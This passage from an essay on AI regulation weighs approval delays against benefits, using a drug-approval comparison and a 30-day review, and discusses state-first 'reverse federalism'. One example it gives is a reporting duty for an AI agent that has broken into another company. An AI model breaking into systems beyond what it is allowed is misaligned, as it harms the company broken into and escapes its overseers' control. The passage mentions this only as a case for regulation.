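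Regulation also delays benefits. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to win American or European approval, partly because regulators expect most drugs to fail. A similar process for AI would keep useful models from doctors and scientists for years. The delays now under discussion are much shorter. A 30-day review delays each model by a month without reducing the number eventually released, and a regulator could give trusted hospitals or laboratories earlier access.

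These objections apply much less to some rules, such as a duty to report that an agent has broken into another company, than to others, such as a fixed limit on training. The reporting duty costs little, delays no product and doesn't require a forecast of what AI will do next, whereas the training limit does and could be badly wrong within a year. Letting states try rules first is one way to get better ones without waiting. OpenAI proposed this in June as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Congress would then start from rules that companies already follow, but would have to fix their outdated thresholds and definitions before copying them.
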